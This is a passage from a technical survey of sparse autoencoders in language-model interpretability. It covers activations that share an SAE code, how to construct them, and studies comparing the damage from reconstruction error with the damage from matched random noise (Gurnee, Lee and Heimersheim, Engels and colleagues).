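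*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the activations with a given set of active latents fill the inside of a convex polyhedron, which has flat faces and no dents. Within this polyhedron, the SAE is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, as Hindupur and colleagues also observed. The activations that also share the latents' exact strengths form a flat slice through the polyhedron. The slice is convex too, so if two activations have the same code, every point on the straight line between them also has it.

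This also holds for TopK, as long as the whole code stays fixed. The region in which a single TopK latent is active can have a more complicated shape. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a study of how SAE latents relate to concepts, notes that a TopK latent's activity also depends on the values of competing latents, so its region can consist of several pieces.

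Convexity makes it easy to combine two real activations, x and an unrelated y, by finding the point closest to y among all those with x's code. This is a standard optimisation problem with a single solution, so the starting point doesn't affect the result. In the example with three latents, let x be (2, 0.5). If y is (7, −0.4), the closest point is (2, −0.4), which keeps y's second number. If y is (7, 3), the closest point is (2, 1), because a latent would switch on if the second number were any higher. The later layer computes −2 from (2, −0.4) and 12 from (2, 1). Jacobsen and colleagues did something similar for images when they paired one image's class scores with another's nuisance variables.

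In practice, a metamer should stay slightly inside the region. Budd and colleagues point out that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are discontinuous at the boundaries, so a rounding error there could switch a latent on or off.

### Fixing the code or fixing the reconstruction

Most experiments on what SAEs leave out either delete the error e or replace it with another. Both changes keep the reconstruction x̂, but encoding the new activation may give a different code.

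Consider a ReLU SAE with two latents and no offsets. The encoder rows are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the decoder directions are the same two vectors. For the activation (3, 3.5), the latents have strengths of 3 and −1.8 + 2.8 = 1. The reconstruction is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 0.8)

Encoding this reconstruction gives 2.4 for the first latent. The second latent's value is −1.44 + 0.64 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. So the code changes from (3, 1) for the original activation to (2.4, 0) for its reconstruction.

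Deleting the error is a change of v = −e, so it preserves the code only if −e satisfies both conditions. Here e is (0.6, 2.7), which is not perpendicular to the first encoder row. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce these conditions. Lieberum and colleagues started each encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions but let training change the two separately. The example shows that even keeping them identical would not have guaranteed that deleting the error preserves the code.

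The second latent disappeared because the first latent's direction points partly away from it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) simulated this kind of interference by adding more and more randomly chosen latent directions to activations in a language model. It concluded that interference could plausibly explain some, but not all, of the latents that went missing with real inputs. For instance, the real losses tended to increase with depth in the model, but the simulated ones did not.

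Other experiments change the latents and keep the error. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this in models that control robots. It multiplies the strengths of chosen latents by a factor, decodes the old and new codes, and adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation, which leaves the error unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also keeps the error unchanged when it ablates latents.

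| Experiment | New activation | Decoded part | Error | Code when encoded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code match | x + v, where v meets both conditions | Same | Changes by v | Same |
| Deleting the error | x̂ | Same | Gone | May differ |
| Swapping the error | x̂ + e′ | Same | From elsewhere | May differ |
| Editing latents | x + D(z′ − z) | Changes | Same | Usually differs |

Swapping the error and matching the code test different claims. If the model's output changes after a researcher swaps the error, the model depends on more than the reconstruction. But the new activation may also have a new code, from which someone might have predicted the change, so the result doesn't refute the claim that the encoder's code determines the output. Refuting that claim requires two activations with the same code but different outputs. "Code" here means the one that the SAE's own encoder assigns. Other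 procedures can assign the same activation a different code from the same dictionary, as *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) does.

Swapped errors can still be a good starting point for a code match. Let v = e′ − e be the change from one error to another, and let A be the matrix whose rows are the encoder rows of the active latents. If those rows are linearly independent, then

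v − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Av

is the part of v that leaves all the active strengths alone. If the only active row is (1, 0) and v is (0.3, 0.4), for example, the formula gives (0, 0.4). The researcher then shrinks this change until no inactive latent exceeds its threshold. What remains is a true metamer that differs from the original in a way that real errors differ.

### Random and worst-case changes

The simplest way to choose among thousands of free directions is at random, but this can easily miss the important ones. Suppose the later layers respond to only 10 of the 2,244 free directions. A random change puts, on average, 10/2,244 or about 0.4% of its squared length into those ten, so the output may barely change. A researcher could try a hundred random changes and wrongly conclude that the code is nearly sufficient.

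One can instead calculate which free change has the largest effect. For small changes,

F(x + v) ≈ F(x) + Jv

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each number in the activation. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the free directions, so that every permitted small change has the form v = Qc. Among changes of a given length, the output moves furthest when c is the top right singular vector of JQ, which is the direction that this matrix stretches most. The top singular value is the size of the output change per unit of distance.

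For example, suppose an activation has three numbers, the output is a single number, and J = (100, 3, 4). The only active latent measures the first number. The output is by far the most sensitive to that number, but changing it would change the code. If only the other two numbers can change, the worst direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), along which the output changes by 5 per unit of distance. A random direction in the same plane changes it by about 3.2 on average, nearly two-thirds as much. In 2,244 dimensions, however, a random direction would on average have about a sixtieth of the worst-case effect on a single output.

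If the output is a set of probabilities, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions can measure the change. Its gradient is zero at the starting point, because the divergence is at its minimum there, so a search that only follows the gradient would never get going. The size of the divergence for a small change is approximately

KL ≈ ½ vᵀIv

where I is the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes. The worst free direction is then Qc, with c the top eigenvector of QᵀIQ.

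Vision researchers developed searches of this kind to compare models of perception. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, hold one model's response fixed while maximizing and minimizing another's. They illustrate this with two models of how strongly a bright square contrasts with its background. The first uses the difference between the two brightnesses, and the second divides that difference by the background's brightness. If brightness can range from 10 to 100 and the search starts from a background of 20 and a square of 40, the difference is held at 20. The second model's value is then highest for a background of 10 and a square of 30, and lowest for a background of 80 and a square of 100. These two pictures are metamers for the first model. If people see a clear difference in contrast between them, the first model is wrong.

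For more complicated models, Wang and Simoncelli find the extremes step by step. At each step, they compute the gradient of the model whose response they are changing and subtract the part that would alter the response of the other model, which they hold fixed. They move in the remaining direction, then make a small correction to restore the fixed response exactly. With an SAE, one would subtract the part of the gradient that lies in the span of the active encoder rows. The set of activations with the same code is flat, so apart from rounding, no correction would be needed until an inactive latent reached its threshold.

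Wang and Simoncelli tried the method on two measures of image quality, mean squared error and structural similarity. Five people compared 200 pairs of synthesised images, made from ten photographs at ten levels of distortion. At middle and high levels, people could distinguish images matched on mean squared error much more easily than images matched on structural similarity, so structural similarity was the better model. They warn that failing to find a visible difference may be inconclusive, because the search can get stuck before it reaches the true extreme. But a visible difference counts against the fixed model regardless of how the search found it.

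*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) used Fisher information to find the small image changes that a model predicts people will notice most and least. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to many models at once, finding a pair of image changes whose relative noticeability differs most across the models. In a comparison of four models of early vision, two random changes produced nearly the same ratio of sensitivities in every model, while the optimised pair clearly separated the models.

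They also describe an earlier method for two models, which finds the change that maximises the ratio of one model's sensitivity to the other's. This would suit approximate code matches, where one could look for the change that moves the network's output most per unit of change in the code. An exact metamer that changes the output would have an infinite ratio.

The worst-case effect within the free directions is more informative when compared with the largest effect of an equally long change in any direction. Every network is sensitive to some directions, and with 2,244 of 2,304 free, at least one sensitive direction is almost certainly among them unless the encoder rows happen to cover the sensitive ones. In the example with J = (100, 3, 4), the two effects are 5 and about 100, which suggests that the latent captures most of what matters.

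The length of the activation can also affect the result. Many transformer components first rescale the activation to a standard size, a step called normalisation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents aligned with directions that the model's final matrix maps to nearly zero. Changing these latents still altered how spread out the model's predictions were, apparently because adding length in one direction shrinks everything else when the vector is normalised. A metamer much longer than the original could change the output in the same way. The code would then have left out the activation's length rather than a fact about the text. Comparing metamers of equal length would separate the two cases.

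### Two prompts with one code

The changes so far apply directly to activations. Finding two prompts with the same code would guarantee that the model really produces both activations, but it is much harder because tokens are discrete. A search can't move from "cat" towards "dog" in small steps, the way it can gradually brighten a pixel.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B. Their method builds up several short prompts, swaps tokens in and out, and keeps the candidates that work best. They found that such searches easily get stuck and that success depends strongly on the starting prompt. The method targets one latent at a time, or two in an extension, whereas a prompt that matched a whole code would have to bring dozens of latents to particular strengths while keeping thousands of others off.

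Two prompts would trivially share a code if they produced the same activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that this practically never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and they prove that, with probability one, a standard transformer gives every prompt a different activation at its last token. The proof has three main steps:

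1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the model's weights (mathematicians call it real-analytic). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume.
2. For some choice of weights the two activations differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of landing on the thin set.
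3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region with volume onto a set without any. Training therefore has no chance of bringing the weights there either.

The theorem assumes random initial weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and smooth components, such as the GELU function that many models use in place of ReLU. One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

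Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. They also recovered the exact text of all 100 prompts they tried, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2's activations at every token.

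These results apply to activations that come from text. Individual steps inside a transformer map different vectors to the same result, so *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only for the inputs they actually receive. Even when a model is injective, its later layers may treat two distinct activations, such as a pair 0.001 apart, in almost the same way.

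If the theorem holds for a model, two different prompts with the same code must have different activations, so they are metamers of the code but not of the network up to that layer.

The theorem does not apply to the codes themselves, because σ has flat stretches and jumps. Exact matches between codes should still be very rare, since an active latent's strength varies smoothly with the activation and both prompts would have to give every active latent the same strength. Exact matches are most likely when neither prompt activates any latents, which makes both codes all zeros. Anyone looking for matching prompts will therefore have to accept codes that match approximately and choose a tolerance.

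### Sentences that barely move the code

No published study appears to have changed an activation while keeping its whole SAE code fixed, then measured the language model's output. The closest published work is on pairs of sentences with similar codes.

Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for changes to a sentence that matter but hardly move the code, such as changing a patient's 3 doses to 8. For two sentences with codes z and z′, he measured the response

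r = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

with a tiny constant added below the line to prevent division by zero. If z is (3, 4) and z′ is (3, 4.5), the response is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A response of 0 would be an exact code match. Balogh treats that as a limiting case and concentrates on the fifth of pairs with the weakest responses.

His 600 sentence pairs cover 16 kinds of change. Six are general: substitutions of meaning, typos, negation, synonyms, swapped numbers and word order. The other ten are medical, such as changes to a drug's name, a unit of measurement or the severity of a condition. He took the last-token activations from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on each model. In Gemma, swapping a number changed a standard SAE's code by about 7% on average, and by only 3.5% in the fifth of pairs where the code changed least.

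Balogh then added a penalty to SAE training to even out the responses within each kind of change. The penalty is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2K²r̄)

for K pairs with an average response of r̄. Two responses of 0.1 and 0.3 give G = 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. So do responses of 0.01 and 0.03, which is why Balogh also reports how large the weakest responses are. The last column of this table gives the share of pairs that still fell below the cutoff for the standard SAE's weakest 20%.

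| Model | Average response in the weakest fifth | Gini coefficient | Pairs still below the old cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.056 | −0.292 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.130 | −0.232 | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.132 | −0.243 | 0% |

The penalty hardly affected how well the SAEs reconstructed general text. Two other training methods, including JumpReLU, changed the average of the weakest responses by less than 0.001, so better-known SAE designs do not solve the problem by themselves. A stronger response may not always be an improvement, because a synonym might leave the meaning of a sentence unchanged, and a weak response would then be appropriate.

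Dividing the response by how far the activation moved is more useful for finding metamers, since a metamer combines a large change in the activation with no change in the code. Balogh also reports this ratio, and by this measure the weakest responses fell by 0.11 to 0.16 in all three models. The penalty may have caused this by making large and small changes in the activation produce similar changes in the code. An SAE trained with the penalty could therefore register the listed kinds of change better and still have plenty of metamers.

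Balogh also trained probes to check whether the codes had lost information. In Qwen, a probe trained on the activations separated negated sentences from the others perfectly, scoring 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the codes scored 0.85 for the standard SAE and 0.91 for the new one. So the standard code had lost some information about negation, at least in a form the probe could use.

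The penalty did not help everywhere. On real chest X-ray reports, it did not reliably improve negation detection, which was already almost perfect with the standard code. A probe for left versus right did worse on Gemma's hardest pairs. When Balogh trained an SAE on Qwen with a penalty only for negation, the score on new sentences fell from 1.00 to 0.81.

All these downstream checks use probes rather than measuring the language model's own output, so they don't show whether the later layers use what the code omits. The reverse failure also occurs. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to a prompt can alter its code without notably affecting the model's activations.

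Balogh's weakest pairs would be good candidates for a direct test. A researcher could take the activations for a sentence and its negation, and find the point closest to the second activation that still has the first one's code. Running the model from that point would show whether its predictions move towards those for the negated sentence. The effect might be small even if the code had missed the negation completely, because the later layers can also read "not" from its own token. For comparison, the researcher could substitute the whole second activation at the same token, which would give the effect of everything that differs there, including what the code captures.

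## Whether reconstruction error disturbs the model more than noise

Finding another activation with exactly the same SAE code as an activation x requires the encoder's weights and a constrained search. SAE researchers routinely run a much simpler experiment, in which they replace x with its reconstruction x̂. This is an approximate metamer test, because x̂ keeps the part of x that the SAE describes but may not have exactly the same code.

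Replacing an activation with its reconstruction always changes the model's predictions somewhat, but so would almost any change to the activation. Researchers have therefore compared the effect of the reconstruction error with that of random changes of the same size. Whether the error disturbs the model more depends heavily on how they choose the random changes.

### Random vectors at the same distance

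The interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee first ran this comparison on GPT-2 small in March 2024. For each activation x, he measured the distance to its reconstruction, ε = ‖x − x̂‖, and drew a random vector at that distance from x. For example, if x is (3, 4) and x̂ is (3, 3), the random vector can be any point on a circle of radius 1 around (3, 4). The reconstruction term in SAE training depends only on distance, so it is the same for every point on the circle.

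Gurnee tested GPT-2 with residual-stream SAEs, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over two million tokens in 16,000 sequences. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random vector, depending on the layer, and the rise in next-token loss was 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological.

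The SAEs' reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, which could have explained the result. Gurnee tested this by shrinking each original activation to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction, and the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions back to the original length slightly increased their KL divergence. Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to the original activation as the reconstruction did about as little damage as random vectors at the same distance from it. The damage from the reconstructions therefore came from the direction of the error, not the loss of length.

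Another possibility was that errors accumulate across tokens. Gurnee had replaced the activation at every token, and later layers combine information from many tokens. SAE errors might resemble each other from token to token, while the random vectors were independent and would partly cancel. The average of ten independent random errors of length 1 has a length of about 0.32, but the average of ten identical errors has a length of 1. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only the 32nd token and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. All the effects shrank, but the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random vector on the predictions at that token and the next, with one exception at layer 11.

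He also drew 500 random vectors for single tokens at layer 6 and compared each token's reconstruction with them. Many reconstructions had about the same effect as a typical random vector, but many others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but the gap was unrelated to how common the token was.

For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention components, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. This is not very surprising, because an attention component adds only one contribution to the residual stream, so a bad reconstruction of its output can do much less damage than a bad reconstruction of the whole stream.

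### Three explanations for the gap

The SAE may leave out whole features. Suppose an activation contains ten features, each with a strength of 1, and a later layer checks whether each one exceeds 0.5. One reconstruction drops a feature completely, for a squared error of 1. Another lowers all ten strengths to about 0.68, for a squared error of about 0.1 per feature and the same total. Only the first changes the later layer's output. Random noise resembles the second because it spreads a little error over many features.

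Gurnee suggested some features that an SAE with a sparsity penalty might drop. GPT-2 encodes a token's position in the text using about 20 dimensions, so describing position accurately could take 20 active latents on every token, in addition to those describing the text. A place such as Central Park may also activate related features for the park, the city, the state and the country. A penalty on active latents favours representing some of these features well and ignoring the rest. Gurnee also considered other possible explanations, namely features that a sum of directions cannot represent, too little training, and some peculiarity of GPT-2.

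The errors may instead be small but lie along directions to which the later layers are unusually sensitive. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small language models, suggests this might happen because SAE training prioritizes directions in which activations vary a lot, which need not be the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. Training could therefore neglect a narrow channel that later layers use.

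Gurnee himself suggested a third explanation, that the random vectors were a poor baseline. He imagined activations that have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and a model that mostly ignores the other 500. Random noise spreads over all 1,000, so half of its squared length has little effect. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to squared length, so noise of the same length confined to the 500 dimensions the model uses would have about twice the effect.

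GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If the model were equally sensitive to some of them and ignored the rest, then by the same reasoning a poor baseline would account for a ratio of 4.5 only if the model used about 170. Such a strict division seems extreme, but a model can be very sensitive to a few directions and slightly sensitive to many others, which would have a similar effect.

### Noise shaped like real activations

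Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had already tried to make random directions more realistic. They drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that each coordinate varied by the same amount and the coordinates varied together in the same way. They then moved a real activation towards a random one and found that GPT-2 was much more sensitive to these changes than to isotropic noise, which is spread evenly in all directions.

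This baseline had the opposite problem. If y is the random activation, moving a fraction t of the way from x to y gives

x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

At t = 0.25, the change adds a quarter of y but also removes a quarter of x. Part of the effect may come from that removal. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, fixed this by subtracting one random activation from another, neither of which is x. They called the result a covariance-random mixture. One can build it in four steps:

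1. Estimate the mean and covariance of real activations at the chosen layer.
2. Draw two random vectors, y₁ and y₂, from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Subtract one from the other, which cancels the mean.
4. Scale y₁ − y₂ to the required length and add it to x.

If real activations had two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, the difference y₁ − y₂ would have variances of 18 and 2. Before scaling, 90% of its average squared length would lie along the first coordinate, compared with 50% for isotropic noise.

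Lee and Heimersheim also made a version from pairs of real activations, which can reproduce clusters and other structure that a normal distribution misses. Their comparison covered five kinds of direction:

| Direction | Construction | Follows the spread of real activations | Subtracts x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction, all equally likely | No | No |
| Covariance-random difference | y − x | Yes | Yes |
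| Real difference | Another real activation − x | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-random mixture | y₁ − y₂ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | One unrelated real activation − another | Yes | No |

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both kinds of difference changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. Both mixtures changed them considerably more than isotropic noise did. The real mixture had only a slightly larger effect than the covariance-random one, so the covariance seems to account for most of why real directions have more effect than isotropic noise. After this result, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its finding about real directions.

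Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens. They reproduced his result with isotropic noise, but the gap mostly disappeared when they used the mixtures. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with various sparsity levels had nearly the same average KL divergence as a covariance-random mixture of equal length. In a forum version of the work, Daniel Lee (2024) reports that the comparison varied across layers, with the reconstruction's KL below the mixture's at some and above it at others. He leaves open whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers cause the variation.

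The averages may also hide differences between tokens. Gurnee found that outcomes varied widely across individual reconstructions. An SAE could match the mixture on average by doing much better on most tokens and much worse on a few. Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

The mixture also has no built-in tendency to move an activation x back along its own direction, as deleting the error can. Suppose x has a squared length of 100, the error has a squared length of 20, and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction. Deleting the error then moves the activation about 4.5 units, including 2 units straight back along x. One of Gurnee's controls included this backward step, because its random vectors had the same length and the same angle to x as the reconstruction. The step hardly increased their effect, but the vectors were otherwise isotropic.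 Combining this control with a realistic covariance would make the comparison fairer.

### The same baseline had flattered the latents

Comparisons with isotropic noise had also made SAE latents look important. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), trained an SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. He set active latents to zero or doubled them, then compared the rise in loss with that from other changes of the same size. The latents had more influence than random directions, which he took as preliminary evidence that they are useful for controlling the model. He warned that isotropic noise was arguably a weak baseline, since activations probably vary more in some directions than in others.

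Both the latents and the error left over after removing them appeared to matter more than noise. These findings are compatible if almost any realistic direction has a larger effect than isotropic noise. Lee and Heimersheim's results support this. Every kind of latent direction they tested had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but some had a larger effect than the covariance-random mixture and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity.

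This matters for metamers because one could easily apply a demanding baseline to the error and a lenient one to the latents. Anyone who excuses the error because it does no more damage than a mixture should judge the latents against the same baseline.

### Unusually harmful or simply used

Gurnee's result and its correction address how harmful the error is for its size, but they do not settle whether the network uses what the SAE leaves out. Suppose deleting the error produces a KL divergence of 0.20. The error looks unusually harmful if isotropic noise of the same length gives 0.06, but ordinary if a mixture gives 0.20. Deleting the error changes the model's predictions by the same amount whichever baseline is used.

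The mixture is also a strange thing to call noise. If an activation is roughly a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, plus a constant, then the difference between two real activations is

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

Lee and Heimersheim use this equation to justify the baseline, because it implies that a real mixture consists of real features, some with negative strengths. Adding such a mixture to an activation inserts meaningful but irrelevant content. If deleting the error does as much damage, that is evidence against a peculiar fault in SAE training, but it also suggests that the error is important.

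A change in the predictions still does not prove that the code is insufficient, because the deleted part might be recoverable from the code, as it is when the reconstruction is always exactly half the activation. The substitution experiment therefore needs further evidence about what the error contains, which Engels and colleagues studied after Gurnee's result.

The baseline is more useful for deciding what to repair. Reducing the error's size is a sensible goal if the error is no worse than a mixture, but if it is much worse, a researcher might gain more by changing which errors the SAE makes. Gao and colleagues found evidence that this can help. In GPT-2 small, with 128 active latents, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs that had the same squared error but used other activation functions, so an SAE's design can change the effect of errors of the same size.

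### The loss in terms of training compute

Neither KL divergence nor a rise in loss has an obvious everyday meaning. Gao and colleagues proposed converting the loss into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. To make the conversion, one needs a curve showing the loss of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Suppose a family of models has these losses:

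| Training compute | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |

The same rise in loss is more serious in a better model. If inserting an SAE into the best model raises its loss from 2.5 to 2.7, the model predicts text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. In a weaker model, a rise from 3.4 to 3.6 is equivalent to losing a little over half the compute, if we interpolate between the rows on a logarithmic scale.

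The usual percentage makes this hard to see. If zeroing the best model's activation gives a loss of 12.5, the SAE has recovered (12.5 − 2.7)/(12.5 − 2.5) = 98% of the loss. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for GPT-4. The real figures reflect the damage from a single SAE at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. Analyses that trace a computation through SAEs at several layers may accumulate more damage.

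Suppose the SAE in the example raises the loss by 0.2, and random noise of the same size as its error raises it by 0.1. The noise alone would leave the model with about 32% of its effective compute, so even an SAE whose errors were no more harmful than this noise would substantially reduce performance.

The conversion has limits. A model that has lost 90% of its effective compute in this sense does not necessarily behave like a smaller model. It might keep rare facts that the smaller model never learned and fail at something the smaller model does easily. Researchers also need a reliable curve for the model family, which few people outside the company that trained it are likely to have. The conversion also misses changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next, because it is based on the loss.

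That last limit can matter. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE whose reconstructions lowered the next-token loss, so the model predicted the text better. But they also produced a KL divergence of 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE at the same sparsity. These KL figures are useful only relative to each other. *ScopeSAE* attributes both results to removing a part of the activation that does not help prediction, which lets the model put more probability on the correct token. Even if so, removing that part changed the output distribution a great deal, so it had been affecting the output. That change counts as a mismatch in a metamer test even though prediction improved.

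### Larger models and newer SAEs

Nobody appears to have published Lee and Heimersheim's comparison for a large recent model. Later work has produced better SAEs and measured the effect of inserting them in many models, but usually without matched noise. SAEBench, a common set of SAE evaluations, reports a KL score that *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives as

1 − KL(original ‖ reconstruction) / KL(original ‖ zeroed activation)

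If zeroing the activation gives a KL divergence of 10 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the score is 0.98. A random mixture that gave 0.2 would also score 0.98. The score shows that using the SAE's reconstruction is much better than zeroing the activation, but not whether the SAE's errors disturb the model more or less than other errors of the same size.

Some newer results bear on Gurnee's explanations, and they clearly show that undertraining matters. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* tested TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. With only eight active latents, the SAE for the larger model explained 96% of the variance at a middle layer, but inserting it raised the model's loss by about 76%. These SAEs had trained on only ten million tokens. With 32 active latents, training on ten times as much text cut the increase in the larger model's loss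 from about 29% to 8%.

For the smaller model with eight active latents, training five times as long reduced the unexplained variance by about a quarter, from 19% to 14%, and halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%. Longer training may correct the more damaging errors first, but there was only one training run per setting, and loss need not fall in proportion to squared error when the changes are large.

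Researchers can also train SAEs directly to preserve the model's predictions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) briefly fine-tunes ordinary SAEs to reduce the KL divergence, which fell significantly. Evidently, an SAE trained only on squared error makes more harmful errors than it has to. The same paper notes that in circuit analyses, which trace how parts of a network produce an output, the error is often among the most important contributors. *ScopeSAE* also reports a case where a larger error did less harm. A design called RouteSAE had a larger normalised squared error than the TopK SAE (0.17 against 0.13) but a lower KL divergence (83 against 109).

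Recent work also complicates the idea of a realistic baseline. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which inflates the variance explained. In GPT-2, the direction holds 97% of the variance, so an SAE that misses 14% of the rest still explains about 99.6% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

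In the models where one direction dominated most, removing it before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the damage from inserting the SAE by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Some of the harm in earlier experiments may have come from SAEs using latents to represent one very large direction, which left fewer for the rest of the activation.

The dominant direction could also distort the covariance-random mixture. If the covariance includes the tokens with massive activations, most of a typical random vector will point along that direction, which contains less than 0.3% of the SAE's squared error. The noise would then match the statistics of real activations but not resemble the SAE's error. This probably had little effect on Lee and Heimersheim's baseline, because mixtures of real activations gave almost the same result, and most pairs of real tokens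 do not include a massive activation. The two mixtures might disagree in other models. Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a noise comparison in Qwen would have to remove the direction itself.

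## What the reconstruction error contains

When two activations have the same sparse code but lead to different predictions, something in their reconstruction errors causes the difference, but the comparison doesn't show what. Researchers have learned about the error by predicting it from the activation, comparing dictionaries, and putting parts of it back into the model.

### Predicting the error from the activation

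Engels and colleagues used linear regression to find the matrix B that comes closest to

Bx = x − x̂

on average over many tokens, leaving out a constant offset. They call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error, so that

x = x̂ + linear error + nonlinear error

These parts can come from different failures. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, and an SAE's only latent copies the first number when it is greater than 1 and is 0 otherwise. The SAE ignores the second number, so the error there equals that number, and a linear rule predicts it perfectly. The error in the first number comes from the threshold. If the first number is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, the errors are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the best straight-line fit to the first number explains only about 7% of their variance.

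The study covered 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on a separate 97,000. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. The linear rule explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Regressions that predicted only the error's squared length did better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance. The paper's abstract gives about half for the vector and over 90% for the length, but results for individual SAEs varied across these ranges.

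The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but most of the linear error, Bx, is something other than this lost length. If Bx only restored length, it would point in nearly the same direction as x, whereas the cosine similarity between them was about 0.5.

At the middle layers with the most SAEs to compare, wider dictionaries had smaller errors, but the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 18 percentage points linear and 12 nonlinear. A wider SAE with a similar number of active latents might leave 20% unexplained, with 8 points linear and still 12 nonlinear. The linear share of the error then falls from 60% to 40%. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens, and the tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly were mostly hard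 for large SAEs too.

The constant part may therefore remain however large the dictionary gets, though this extrapolates from the sizes available. At other layers, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, and allowing more active latents also reduced it. Improving the encoder hardly reduced the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed and searched for a better set of latents for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

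### What a linear error implies

The linear error could be features that the SAE has not learned yet, since missing features produce linear error, like the ignored second number in the example. But other failures produce it too. If an SAE's reconstruction were always 90% of the activation x, the error would be exactly 0.1x, and a linear rule would predict it perfectly even though no feature was missing.

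Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three terms:

error = missing features + dense content + introduced error

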